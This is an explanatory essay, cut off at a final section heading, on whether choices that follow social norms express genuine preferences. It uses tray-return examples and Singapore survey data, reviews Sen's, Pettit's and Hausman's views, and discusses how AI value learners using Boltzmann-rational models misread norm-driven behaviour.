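# Whether norm-conforming choices express a person's genuine preferences

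## What is asked when a choice follows a social norm

People often do what those around them expect, such as queuing, tipping the waiter, or lowering their voices in a library. Moral philosophers and economists have long asked whether such choices express a person's own preferences, and psychologists have approached the question differently, through research on conformity. The question has recently become a practical one too, because engineers now build AI systems that infer what people want from what they do.

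When someone follows a social norm, it can be hard to tell whether they like what they are doing or are doing it because others expect it. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) illustrates this with a visitor to a foreign country, in a cafeteria with no signs about trays. The visitor sees a customer return a tray and can't tell whether that person likes returning trays or is following a rule. Another customer walks out, leaving a tray on the table, and a bystander loudly scolds them. The scolding gives the visitor much more evidence about whether there is a rule.

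A diner who returns her tray may like a tidy table, or she may not care about tidiness but think it wrong to leave a mess for a stranger. She may also want the people at the next table to think well of her, or fear a scolding like one she once saw someone get. These motives can mix, and at a busy lunchtime they all lead her to return the tray. In an empty canteen, a diner who likes tidiness or thinks the act right would still return it, while one who wants approval or fears reproach would have little reason to.

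### Preferences and norms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone, compares options, and concerns what is worth having or doing rather than what is the case. Philosophers disagree about what the ranking must take into account, and this affects whether the diner prefers to return her tray. If only her own comfort counts, she prefers to leave it and avoid the walk, but she may well prefer to return it if everything she cares about counts, including the opinion of the next table.

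A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices or defines by them. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the stricter version, which defines preferences by choices, in 1938 to rid economic theory of mental states. On the simplest such definition, X ranks at least as high as Y for a person if the person chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. The diner returned her tray when she could have left it, so returning it ranks at least as high for her as leaving it, whatever her motive.

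Inferring preferences from choices works only if the choices are consistent, and norms can make them inconsistent. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. When the fruit basket holds one last apple, Erna takes nothing. When it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. An observer who treats these choices as a ranking of desserts must conclude that she prefers taking nothing to taking the apple, and also that she prefers taking the apple to taking nothing. The contradiction disappears if the observer knows that polite guests don't take the last piece, but that knowledge isn't in the record of Erna's choices.

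A social norm is a shared informal rule that people follow partly because they believe that others follow it and think it should be followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts norms with the common habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people keep whether or not they expect others to do the same.

The definition joins two beliefs that can exist separately. One is about what people do, which psychologists call a descriptive norm, and the other is about what people think one ought to do, which they call an injunctive norm. In a canteen where the tray rack is beside the exit, nearly everybody may return their tray without anyone minding if a newcomer doesn't. In another, most trays stay on the tables although most diners disapprove of leaving them there. A visitor can learn what people do by counting trays, but learning what they approve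 of is harder because disapproval may stay hidden until somebody breaks the rule and somebody else objects.

A personal norm is what a person thinks right regardless of what others do or think, such as "I ought to take my tray back." The belief "The others think I ought to take my tray back" is only about other people, and the diner can hold it while privately finding the practice silly. An observer can easily confuse the two, but according to the more recent Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Norms*, often only the belief about others' opinions affects what people do.

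### Trays in Singapore

Singapore provides a city-wide version of the tray example. Its hawker centres are large public food halls where customers carry their meals to shared tables, and for years the government urged them to return their trays. In a telephone survey of 1,402 residents in late 2020, 92% said that patrons should have to clear their tables where return facilities exist, and 76% said that they returned their own trays or crockery most of the time. The National Environment Agency reported in *Vast Majority Surveyed Feel That Patrons Should Be Required To Clear Their Tables* (2021) that the actual return rate at most centres was about 30%. Inferring diners' opinions from the abandoned trays would therefore have given a badly wrong answer.

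The agency also noticed that tray-return rates could differ widely between centres of similar size, layout and clientele. Diners returned 60% to 75% of trays at some centres and 10% to 25% at others. The agency suggested that diners copy what they see other diners do. That is plausible, though a comparison between centres can't rule out other local differences as the cause.

It was also unclear what an abandoned tray meant. In the same survey, 47% thought that clearing one's own table deprives cleaners of their jobs, so some people may have left their trays out of consideration for the cleaners. The National Environment Agency had already dismissed this belief as false and "a mere excuse" in *NEA Launches Tray Return Programme To Keep Our Hawker Centres Clean* (2020). It may have been an excuse for some people and a sincere reason for others, and an abandoned tray looks the same either way.

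From September 2021, diners who left their trays at Singapore's hawker centres could receive written warnings, and repeat offenders could face fines or court charges. The tray return rate rose from 65% in August 2021 to 93% by April 2024, according to the National Environment Agency's *Cleaner Tables In Hawker Centres And Coffeeshops*. After enforcement began, diners may have returned their trays to avoid a legal penalty as well as to follow a social norm.

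Most diners say they clear up after a meal out of social responsibility, not to avoid a fine. Singapore Management University (2023) surveyed 2,020 residents in 2022, and 78.4% gave social responsibility as their reason. When Singapore Management University (2026) repeated the survey, it was again the most common reason, at 77.7%, and 95.5% said they returned their trays every time. What people say about returning trays now agrees well with the official count, but there is no such check on the motives they report. Those reports call for caution because people expect a good citizen to claim to act from social responsibility.

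The record of penalties gives some independent support. Officers issued 2,984 warning letters in the first half of 2024, 628 in the first half of 2025 and 52 in the first half of 2026, while the return rate at hawker centres held at 94%, as AsiaOne reported in *NEA issues 52 warnings, 3 fines over tray return lapses* (2026). Since the share of abandoned trays hardly changed, the drop in warnings probably reflects lighter enforcement more than better behaviour. Fear of a fine therefore looks like a weak explanation for most diners' behaviour, though it can't be ruled out, because 92.2% of the residents in the later university survey still knew about the enforcement. Even without that fear, diners might return their trays out of habit, conviction or concern about what other diners would think.

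### How a value learner reads the tray

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, words or ratings. Its designers need some assumption about how choices relate to values, and the usual one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. In inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method of this kind, the system observes behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in statistical mechanics:

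P(choice) ∝ exp(β × U(choice))

Here P is the probability that the person makes a given choice, and U is the utility of that choice to the person, or its expected utility if the outcome is uncertain. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option. Researchers use the same formula when people compare two chatbot answers and mark the one they prefer, so the difficulty with the tray arises there too, as well as in systems that watch physical behaviour.

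With only two options the formula reduces to something one can work out by hand:

β × [U(return) − U(leave)] = ln[P(return) / P(leave)]

Suppose a value learner treats Singapore's diners as one average person and doesn't model norms or fines. At a return rate of 30%, the right-hand side is about −0.85, so the learner infers that the diner mildly prefers to leave the tray. The value rises to 0.62 at 65% and 2.75 at 94%, where the diner appears to strongly prefer returning trays if β has stayed the same. A larger β could also explain the rise from 65% to 94%, since it strengthens an existing preference. But because it can't reverse a preference, the learner has to attribute the switch from leaving trays to returning them to a change in U.

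So the formula treats the diner as wanting to return the tray, and it combines in one number her liking for tidiness, her convictions, her wish for approval and her fear of reproach. This may do no harm when the system predicts tomorrow's lunch in the same hall, but it leads to mistakes when the system applies the result elsewhere. A household robot that had learned from her lunches might clear her plate as soon as she put down her fork, even though she would rather leave it until morning when she is at home alone.

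Tan and colleagues have wider objections to the formula. People depart from the best choice systematically as well as randomly, and they act for reasons that a single score doesn't capture. Drawing on Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), Tan and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Designers reasonably assume that this hypothesis is false. Norms create a similar problem, but the alternative reading is less absurd, and we can't use common sense to decide which reading to reject.

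### Three questions in one

Whether the diner "really" prefers to return her tray involves three separate questions: what an observer may infer from the act, whether the norm she follows is her own, and what "preference" means. Answering them requires different kinds of evidence.

One question is what an observer can infer about a person's private values from a choice that follows a norm. If a diner returns her tray in a crowded canteen, the utility of doing so can be written as v + n, where v is the value she would act on if others' expectations had no influence, and n is what those expectations add. The total is 3 if v = 1 and n = 2, but also if v = −1 and n = 4. Watching her return trays in the same crowded canteen, however often, therefore can't show whether she mildly likes or mildly dislikes doing it. It helps to observe her choice when n is different, for example when there are no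 onlookers, when she is in a country without the rule, or when she has just learned that nobody else cares. Laboratory experiments create such variation by changing what participants expect of one another or who can see them. Researchers also look for it in ordinary life through field studies and comparisons between cultures, and economists fit utility functions with a separate term for the norm.

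The situations people choose to enter can also show what they prefer. The 2011 encyclopedia entry recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone and in secret so they would not have to share their prey. An observer who saw only the sharing would have learned little about what they wanted. Someone who goes out of her way to eat where there are no trays gives similar evidence.

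Ordinary people make some allowance for social setting when they judge what others want. They normally infer that someone who takes a hard route to a goal wants it badly. But when participants in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) read stories about two people at a food truck, in which one might walk away, cut a burrito in two or bite straight into it, the closeness of the relationship changed what they inferred about the person's desires and how burdensome the actions were. Tan and Ong likewise found that people separate norms from desires when they judge others, though this doesn't show whether their judgments are correct.

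Whether the norm is the diner's own is harder to determine, because the question puts the split between v and n in doubt. Suppose her parents scolded her about trays until she began returning them unprompted, and she now feels guilty if she forgets. Social scientists call this internalisation, in which a rule that a person first followed because of others comes to motivate her without them. The expectation that was part of n is now part of v. One can regard the result as her own value, since most people acquired most of their values similarly, or as her parents' continuing influence.

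Psychologists can test whether conformity changes private judgement or only public behaviour, and whether it lasts when nobody is watching. But lasting compliance doesn't necessarily show that someone endorses the norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has suggested that people carry a norm learned in a small group into new encounters as a default, and drop it only when its disadvantages clearly become too great. A diner alone in the canteen may be following such a default, out of neither conviction nor fear. Deciding which histories make a value someone's own requires a theory of autonomy, which experiments can't supply.

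Experiments can do even less to settle what "preference" means. Two people could agree on every fact about the diner, including her thoughts on the way to the rack, and still disagree about whether she preferred to go. Some economists hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. Their opponents hold that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices. The evidence is mostly argument about what the concept is for, and its uses conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people choose partly out of concern for others, for justice and for convention, so a notion of preference that closely follows their choices will be a poor guide to their welfare. A notion that follows their welfare will often fail to predict what they choose. Amartya Sen argued that people can choose against their preferences, and Daniel Hausman replied that preferences already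 include norms, so the two would describe the diner's choice in incompatible terms.

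## Sen's argument that people can choose against their preferences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. He thought this was close enough to the truth for studying war and trade, though he didn't believe it of real people and called the typical man of his century an "impure egoist". In *Rational Fools* (1977), first given as a lecture at Oxford, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that this assumption had lasted more because of how economists defined their terms than because of evidence about human motives.

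Economists commonly derive utility from people's choices, an approach known as revealed preference. When someone chooses x over y, they give x a higher number than y, call the number her utility, and conclude that she has maximised her utility. Sen pointed out that an egoist, "a raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant would all count as maximising their own utility if their choices were consistent. He called the method "a robust piece of evasion", and noted that Joseph Butler had preached against similar reasoning in the 1720s.

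The problem is that "preference" shifts from meaning what a person chose to meaning what is good for her. Economists also used the same ranking to express what she thinks ought to happen. Sen objected that one ranking can't represent all three, and that a person with no use for the distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*). The diner from the previous section might be more comfortable leaving her tray, think she ought to return it, and return it. An economist with only one ranking has to let the last of these facts replace the other two.

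Sen did not call the theory empty, since it requires people to choose consistently and they might not. But he thought this requirement was hard to test in daily life. Someone who eats fish on Monday and beans on Tuesday may like variety, and someone who orders something different a year later may have changed her tastes. He guessed that, in a poll, some economists would call the theory untestable, some would say it had survived its tests, and some would say it was plainly false.

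### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways other people can affect a choice. In sympathy, someone else's condition affects one's own welfare. In commitment, a person acts for a reason that doesn't depend on her own welfare. In Sen's example, you feel sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick. You show commitment if hearing about it leaves you feeling no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

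Sympathy and commitment can both lead a diner to return her tray. One diner feels bad when she watches a tired cleaner collect other people's plates, and better when she spares him the work. Another feels little for the cleaner but thinks it wrong to leave a mess for somebody else. Sen regarded action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because the person is pleased by another's pleasure and pained by another's pain. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, develops this remark into a definition with three conditions: the act makes another person better off, it makes the actor better off, and she wouldn't have done it without the prospect of her own gain. By this definition, the first diner acts from sympathy only if she would have left her tray on the table had she not expected to feel better for returning it.

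Sen gave two definitions of commitment. On the narrower one, a person knowingly chooses an act that will leave her worse off than another act open to her. On the broader one, the act may also be the best for her, provided that this isn't why she chose it. To identify such cases, Sen proposed asking whether she would have done the same if she had expected to lose by it. Peacock infers that a committed choice may raise the chooser's welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. On this reading, the choice is "counter-preferential" because she acts on a moral reason and not on her preferences. "Moral" here includes loyalty to a class or a community, and Sen warned that commitment doesn't make people especially noble.

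Sen's question, whether a person would have made the same choice at a loss to herself, is useful but can mislead. Suppose a diner returns her tray today to impress her colleagues, but would have returned it from conviction if they had stayed at the office. She passes the test because she would have done the same at a loss, even though she didn't act from conviction today. The test picks out everyone whose conviction would have been enough to make them act, including people who acted for another reason.

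It also follows that conforming to a norm is often not a commitment. A diner who clears up because she fears a scolding or wants approval from the next table is acting in her own interest. Her conduct fits the old self-interested model once the economist counts embarrassment among the things she wants to avoid. Sen's argument concerns the diner who would put up with the walk to the rack, and even some embarrassment, because she thinks that clearing up is what one does.

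### Two boys and two apples

To separate the two motives, Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large apple. The first protests that this is grossly unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the smaller one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the smaller one.

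The reply succeeds if the first boy would have acted from sympathy. Suppose the large apple is worth 3 to him and the small one 1, and that he also enjoys his friend's enjoyment, which adds 3 if the friend gets the large apple and 0.5 if the friend gets the small one. Taking the small apple then gives him 1 + 3 = 4, and taking the large one gives him 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. He would have chosen the small apple because it gave him the higher total, and he gets that same total when his friend grabs the large one.

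If the first boy gets no enjoyment from his friend's pleasure, the large apple is worth 3 to him and the small one 1. He would still have taken the small one because he thinks it the decent thing to do, even though it meant giving up 2 units of welfare. If his friend had been equally decent, the first boy would have had the large apple. His complaint now makes sense, because he lost something he wanted to someone who didn't accept the restraint he would have accepted himself. Sen inferred from the boy's anger that commitment was the likelier motive.

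The boy's anger is weaker evidence than it seems that he would have chosen against his preference, because he calls his friend's act unfair, and a person can object to unfairness without losing anything by it. Suppose both boys know a rule that whoever chooses should take the smaller apple, and the friend broke it. Even if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy and been perfectly happy with it, he could still be angry about the breach, just as a guest who dislikes cake may object when somebody takes the largest slice. His anger shows that he accepts some standard for choosers, but it doesn't show that he would have followed the standard if doing so left him worse off. He also gave up nothing by saying what he would have done, because the large apple was already gone.

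The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story demonstrates commitment. One difficulty is identifying what the first boy was supposed to be committed to. If he was committed to his friend's having the better apple, the friend's choice brought that about, and the protest is as puzzling as before. The commitment has to be to a rule like "when I choose, I take the smaller one", together with the thought that others should do the same when they choose. Philosophers call such a requirement agent-relative because it refers back to the person it binds. It applies to what each boy does with his own choice, not to which boy ends up with which apple.

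Peacock (2011), in *Sen's Apples*, responds to Brennan along these lines, treating one type of commitment as following social norms and linking it to agent-relativity. That seems the best way to defend the story, though it changes what the story illustrates. The boy now looks like a much more ordinary person, who would keep a rule of manners and expects the same from others, rather than someone with an unusual concern for his friend. In the introduction to a later book on commitment, Peacock concedes that the example "leaves much unclear".

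### Welfare, goals and choices

In the 1980s Sen divided the idea of the self-interested person into three assumptions that can fail separately. *Self-centred welfare* means a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes or enjoys. *Self-welfare goal* means her only goal is to increase her own welfare. *Self-goal choice* means she makes each choice to pursue her own goals, whatever they are.

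Sympathy violates only the assumption of self-centred welfare. The diner who feels better when the cleaner has less to do still pursues her own welfare, which now depends partly on his. A diner who wants the cleaner to have an easier day for his own sake, even if she never learns of it, has a goal beyond her own welfare. This violates the self-welfare goal assumption, but she still acts to bring about something she wants. Self-goal choice fails only when a person lets something other than her own goals determine her choice. The essay *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*, which applies Sen's ideas to philanthropy, gives social norms as a standard case, in which people restrict the pursuit of their own goals because a rule discourages it.

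Someone who follows a norm can therefore break any of the assumptions or none. The diner who returns the tray to avoid a scolding breaks none. Sen is more interested in the diner who would like to leave, has no particular wish for a clean hall, and returns the tray because that is the rule. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) argued that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals are already unselfish. He defended this stronger claim against economists such as Gary Becker, who had widened self-interest to include concern for others.

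Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, did not go as far as Sen. She accepted that people's welfare depends on more than material consumption but, according to *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality*, kept self-goal choice, the assumption that people's choices are guided only by their own goals. On such an account, a villager who obeys a fishing rule would still be choosing what serves her goals best, given the discomfort she would feel if she broke it.

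### The last apple

Sen's later work contains a more precise argument about norms, and it too involves fruit. The previous section described Erna, who politely leaves the last apple in the basket. Suppose now that the basket may hold a second apple. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the nicer apple and z taking the plainer one. Write C(S) for what she chooses from a set of options S:

C({x, y}) = {x}

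C({x, y, z}) = {y}

When the nicer apple is the only one, she takes nothing. When there are two, she takes the nicer one. This violates a standard condition that economists call contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a large set is also chosen from any smaller set that still contains it:

if y ∈ C(S) and y ∈ T ⊆ S, then y ∈ C(T)

Here S is {x, y, z} and T is {x, y}. Erna chose y from S, so the condition requires her to choose y from T, but she chose x. No fixed utility numbers can represent both choices, because choosing x from T requires u(x) > u(y) and choosing y from S requires u(y) > u(x). Sen called this kind of pattern menu dependence, since the ranking of two options seems to depend on what else is available.

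Nothing is wrong with Erna. Suppose that she ranks y above z and z above x throughout, and write K(S) for the options that her manners permit. She then picks the best permitted option:

C(S) = the highest-ranked option in K(S)

With one apple (y) in the basket, the permitted set is K({x, y}) = {x}, so she takes nothing (x). With a second apple (z), K({x, y, z}) = {x, y, z}. She may take either apple, because the other will remain for somebody else, and she takes y. Her ranking is the same in both cases, and only the permitted set changes. The one-apple case formally represents choosing against a preference, because she ranks the apple above nothing but takes nothing.

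Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from such cases that nobody can decide whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to the objectives, values or norms behind them. Economists can restore consistency by counting "taking the last apple" as a different act from "taking an apple", once they know about the norm.

Menu dependence isn't always evidence of a norm, however. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. These choices also violate contraction consistency, but here the visitor leaves because they have learned something about the host from the offer. A violation shows that the list of options leaves something out, but an observer still has to find out what.

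The Boltzmann formula can't represent either explanation if it gives each option a fixed utility, because a second apple in the basket then can't change the odds between taking the nicer apple and taking nothing. A learner that observed Erna facing each basket equally often would infer that she was indifferent between the nicer apple and nothing, even though she likes apples and her behaviour is perfectly predictable.

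### Acting on a ranking one doesn't hold

Norm-followers may also behave as if they had a different ranking altogether. Sen developed this idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Two diners who share a table can be in that position. Suppose each of them scores the four outcomes like this, from her own point of view:

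| Outcome | True score | "As if" score |
|---|---|---|
| I leave my tray, you clear yours | 4 | 3 |
| We both clear | 3 | 4 |
| We both leave our trays | 2 | 2 |
| I clear my tray, you leave yours | 1 | 1 |

By the true scores, each diner does better by leaving her tray, whatever the other does, so both leave their trays and each gets 2. If both instead act on the "as if" scores, which rank mutual clearing first, and each expects the other to clear, then both clear. Each then gets 3 by her true scores, which is more than she gets when both act on those scores.

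Enlightened self-interest doesn't explain this choice. Once the other diner has cleared her tray, the first would do still better by leaving hers, but she clears it. If the first diner is a stranger who will never eat there again, she can't be protecting future cooperation either. An observer who inferred her ranking from her behaviour would arrive at the "as if" scores and believe that she likes mutual clearing best.

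People may also have views about which ranking they ought to have. John Harsanyi had earlier given each person two preference rankings, one personal and one ethical, but *Amartya Sen's commitments* reports Sen's objection that this leaves open what a person does when the two conflict. Sen proposed a ranking of rankings. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian food more" would rather have a ranking that puts the vegetable dish above the lamb than the one she has now. She may order the vegetable dish for that reason while still liking lamb better. The proposal describes her conflict well but doesn't predict which dish she will order on a given occasion.

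### Pettit's objection

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepted much of Sen's argument but rejected its most radical part. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005) he distinguished goal-modifying from goal-displacing commitment. In goal-modifying commitment, other people's interests or a moral principle change a person's goals, and she then pursues the new ones. In goal-displacing commitment, she sets her own goals aside and acts on something else, such as another person's goals. The first kind conflicts only with self-welfare goal. Pettit thought the second kind, which conflicts with self-goal choice, made no sense.

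His reason comes from the ordinary idea of intentional action. We explain why someone did something on purpose by saying what her goal was and how she thought the act would achieve it. If the diner deliberately carries her tray to the rack, she has a goal, even if it is only to comply with the rule. If she adopts a stranger's goal and works toward it, it has become one of her goals too. An action that served none of her goals would be more like a twitch than an intentional action.

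Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Pettit thought rational choice theory could accommodate committed action if economists distinguished "phenomenal" desires from "non-phenomenal" ones. A phenomenal desire is roughly one that a person feels, like a craving for the large apple. She can have a non-phenomenal desire without any such feeling, simply by being disposed to act for an end she believes she has reason to pursue. The diner may feel no longing to return her tray but still desire to do it in the non-phenomenal sense.

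An example in Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009) tests the objection. A passenger is sitting in a sunny window seat, and her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is a silly waste of his time and would rather have the sun, but she lowers the blind. She doesn't share his goal, since she would be pleased if he read the news instead. Pettit can answer that she has a goal of her own, to let other people get on with their lives. Sen thinks she is following a rule of decent behaviour, which limits how she pursues her goals but isn't one of them.

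### Shared goals and rules

Hans Bernhard Schmid defended Sen's claim by questioning whether every goal belongs to an individual. He accepted Pettit's objection for individual goals but argued that people also have shared goals. When two friends carry a piano upstairs, each lifts one end because they are moving it together, and neither could explain the lifting without mentioning that joint activity. Sharing a goal also creates obligations. If one friend puts her end down and goes home, the other can complain in a way he couldn't about a passer-by who happened to be lifting at the same time. Schmid concluded that shared goals don't reduce to a set of individual ones, so a person who acts on a shared goal needn't be acting on a goal of her own.

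Sen connected commitment to social identity. Members of a family, a profession or a neighbourhood may ask what *we* should do before they ask what each of them wants. Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment and Morality*, defends this part of his work by describing the self as someone who can reflect critically on her preferences and goals, and whose principles and commitments partly make her who she is. On this view, a person who sets a goal aside because of a commitment can still be expressing who she is.

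These replies fit some norms much better than others. Regular customers of a hawker centre might well regard a clean hall as something they maintain together. It is harder to find a joint project in Erna's restraint at a stranger's dinner table, or between the passenger and a neighbour whose game she despises. Pettit can also reply that each of the piano movers has the goal *that we get it upstairs*. Schmid can say that this goal depends on the shared one, but it is still each mover's own goal, which is all the objection requires.

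Rule-following gives Sen a better answer, because rules and goals guide conduct differently. Someone with a goal normally looks for ways to advance it. If Erna's goal were for an apple to remain in the basket, she might bring a spare one or distract the guest who is reaching for the last. Instead, she only refrains from taking it herself, and if another guest takes it, she hasn't failed at anything. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win looks for good moves among the legal ones. It would be odd to describe her as trading off two aims, winning and obeying the rules, on each turn.

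A defender of self-goal choice can still, without contradiction, write the rule down as a goal: *that I, tonight, not take the last apple*. But if every restriction a person observes counts as a goal of hers, then she acts on her own goals by definition, and the claim is as irrefutable and uninformative as the revealed-preference theory that Sen mocked in 1977. Pettit is right that deliberate action has a purpose, and nobody should read Sen as saying that a norm-follower walks to the tray rack without one. Sen's stronger claim survives only in a more modest form, that a person's choice can result from both a ranking and a restriction on what she will consider doing, and that the two respond differently when circumstances change.

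Sen's weaker claim, that choice is not a reliable guide to the chooser's welfare, has held up much better. Pettit and Hausman both accept that commitment is an important kind of action that economists have neglected. According to Peter and Schmid, the two disagree with Sen's next step, his argument that rational choice theory can't accommodate commitment. Sen left open how common commitment is. He expected its importance to vary between areas of life, and he thought researchers would need introspection and discussion, as well as records of choice, to detect it. The Singapore surveys of diners' motives are evidence of this kind.

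Erna chose against her preference if "preference" means her ranking of desserts, but not if it means her overall judgment after weighing both manners and appetite. Hausman thinks economists should use the word in the second sense.

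## Hausman's argument that preferences already include norms

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, agrees with Sen that people often act from duty, loyalty or good manners even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, but he disagrees about how to describe such behavior. Hausman (2005) argued in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* that economists need only one concept of preference, and that they would serve Sen's concerns better by studying the many factors that shape it. On this view, Erna, the polite guest who leaves the last apple, prefers to leave it, partly because of her manners.

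Ordinary speech doesn't settle what counts as a preference. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, points out that we ask about preferences by asking which option people would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. A diner holding her tray might say that she would choose to return it, would like leaving it better, and thinks returning it is better. Sen took such differences as a reason to keep several concepts of preference. Hausman argues for a single concept based on what economists use it to do.

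### A total ranking

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. In a reply to his critics, Hausman (2024) explains that by an evaluation he means only a ranking that influences choices. A preference is comparative, unlike a want or a wish. It is subjective because people rank the options as they understand them, so a diner who believes that clearing tables puts cleaners out of work ranks her options with that belief in mind. It is total because everything that influences a person's choice, apart from their beliefs and the limits on what they can do, does so through the ranking.

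A partial ranking compares options in one respect only. Hausman's examples are Jill's ranking of options by her own enjoyment and her ranking by the expected benefit to her uncle. Neither ranking is her preference unless she cares about nothing else. Her total ranking needn't be wise or carefully considered. Parts of it may be based on a whim, and she may abandon it when she thinks harder.

Most people use the word "preference" more narrowly. Someone who says "I'd prefer to stay, but I promised to go" has weighed many considerations but left out the promise, which competes with the preference. Hausman calls this everyday notion an "overall" evaluation and admits that economists depart from it. He thinks they are free to do so, as long as they make the change clear and their practice matches it.

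### From the axioms to the motives

Hausman's argument starts from ordinal utility theory, the part of economics that represents people's rankings by numbers. He finds five assumptions in the way economists use it:

1. Completeness: of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z.
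3. Context independence: her ranking of x and y doesn't change with the setting or with what else is available.
4. Stability: her ranking stays largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
5. Choice determination: she never chooses an option when she knows she could have one that she prefers.

Textbooks usually list only completeness and transitivity as axioms. Hausman claims that preferences must be the sort of thing of which all five axioms *could* be true. He grants that all five have counterexamples, and he doesn't treat them as a definition, since a person with an incomplete ranking still has preferences.

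Hausman's argument relies mainly on choice determination, the axiom that people do not knowingly pass over an available option they prefer. Suppose a diner would be more comfortable leaving her tray and knows that she can, but returns it because she thinks she ought to. If her ranking by comfort were her preference, her choice would violate the axiom. The same reasoning rules out any ranking that omits a motive that could change her choice. Her preference ranking must therefore already include her sense of duty, her manners and her wish for approval. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, a chapter of his book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman concludes that for economists "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices".

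The conclusion follows only if one accepts the axiom of choice determination, and Sen's idea of commitment amounts to denying it. Hausman therefore needs a reason to keep the axiom, and his best one comes from game theory. If the scores of the two diners in the prisoner's dilemma reflect only some of what they care about, nobody can work out from the scores what they will do. Hausman asks, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" (quoted in Lehtinen 2013, *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*). Like the game theorist Ken Binmore, he holds that players who cooperate, as the diners do when they both clear their trays, are either irrational or playing a different game with different scores.

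Lehtinen also wants the scores in a game to include every motive, but he found a gap in the argument. Preferences and beliefs don't determine what players do without a solution concept, which is a rule for working out which strategies they will pick. Game theorists have to represent commitment somewhere, but they could put it into that rule and leave the scores alone. Lehtinen expects this to be very difficult to do formally, and he may be right, but it would let theorists represent commitment without counting it as a preference.

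That leaves convenience as the main reason for a single total ranking, as Hausman says himself. He describes the ranking as a modelling choice that is sensible for many of economists' purposes but very poor for understanding how people deliberate. So his claim that preferences include norms is a proposal about how to classify the causes of action. No experiment could refute it, and we can't learn from it how much norms matter to anyone.

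### What goes into the total

On Hausman's account, the diner who returns her tray prefers, all things considered, to return it, even if she would enjoy leaving it more. We still have to find out which partial rankings produced this total ranking.

Hausman suggests multi-attribute utility functions as one way to study this. These give an option a score for each of its attributes and then combine the scores, most simply by adding them. Here are three invented diners. Each number says how much better returning the tray is than leaving it, in one respect and for that diner:

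| Diner | Comfort | Tidiness | Duty | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bea | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cleo | −2 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

Ana likes a clean hall. Bea thinks she shouldn't leave a mess for others. Cleo thinks the rule about returning trays is mildly wrong because it takes work away from cleaners, but she cares a lot about what the people at the next table think of her. All three prefer returning their trays to leaving them, and by the same amount. With β = 1 in the Boltzmann formula, each returns her tray 88% of the time.

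Their behavior diverges when circumstances change, in ways that an observer who knew only their original totals could not have predicted. If nobody is watching, Cleo's total falls to −3 and she returns her tray 5% of the time, while Ana and Bea carry on as before. If the staff keep the hall clean by clearing every table within seconds, Ana's total falls to −1 and she returns her tray 27% of the time.

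*Taking Preferences Seriously* (Decancq, 2013), a review of the book, sets out Hausman's terms for the two levels. Final preferences rank the alternatives a person can choose between, and distal preferences rank the properties and consequences of those alternatives. Beliefs connect them. Ana's distal preference for a clean hall gives her a final preference for returning the tray only because she believes that her tray makes a difference. Hausman insists on the second level because economics would otherwise be trivial, since the explanation for anything a person did would be that they preferred it.

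The economist Decancq replies that this may only postpone the problem, since the distal preferences still have to be explained. This is a serious limitation for social norms, because whether Bea's sense of duty is her own or a leftover of her upbringing is a question about where a distal preference came from. Hausman describes the typical economist as answering such questions with "That's not my department". He would like economists to say more, though he doubts that they will ever agree on one theory of how preferences form.

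### Redescribing the apple

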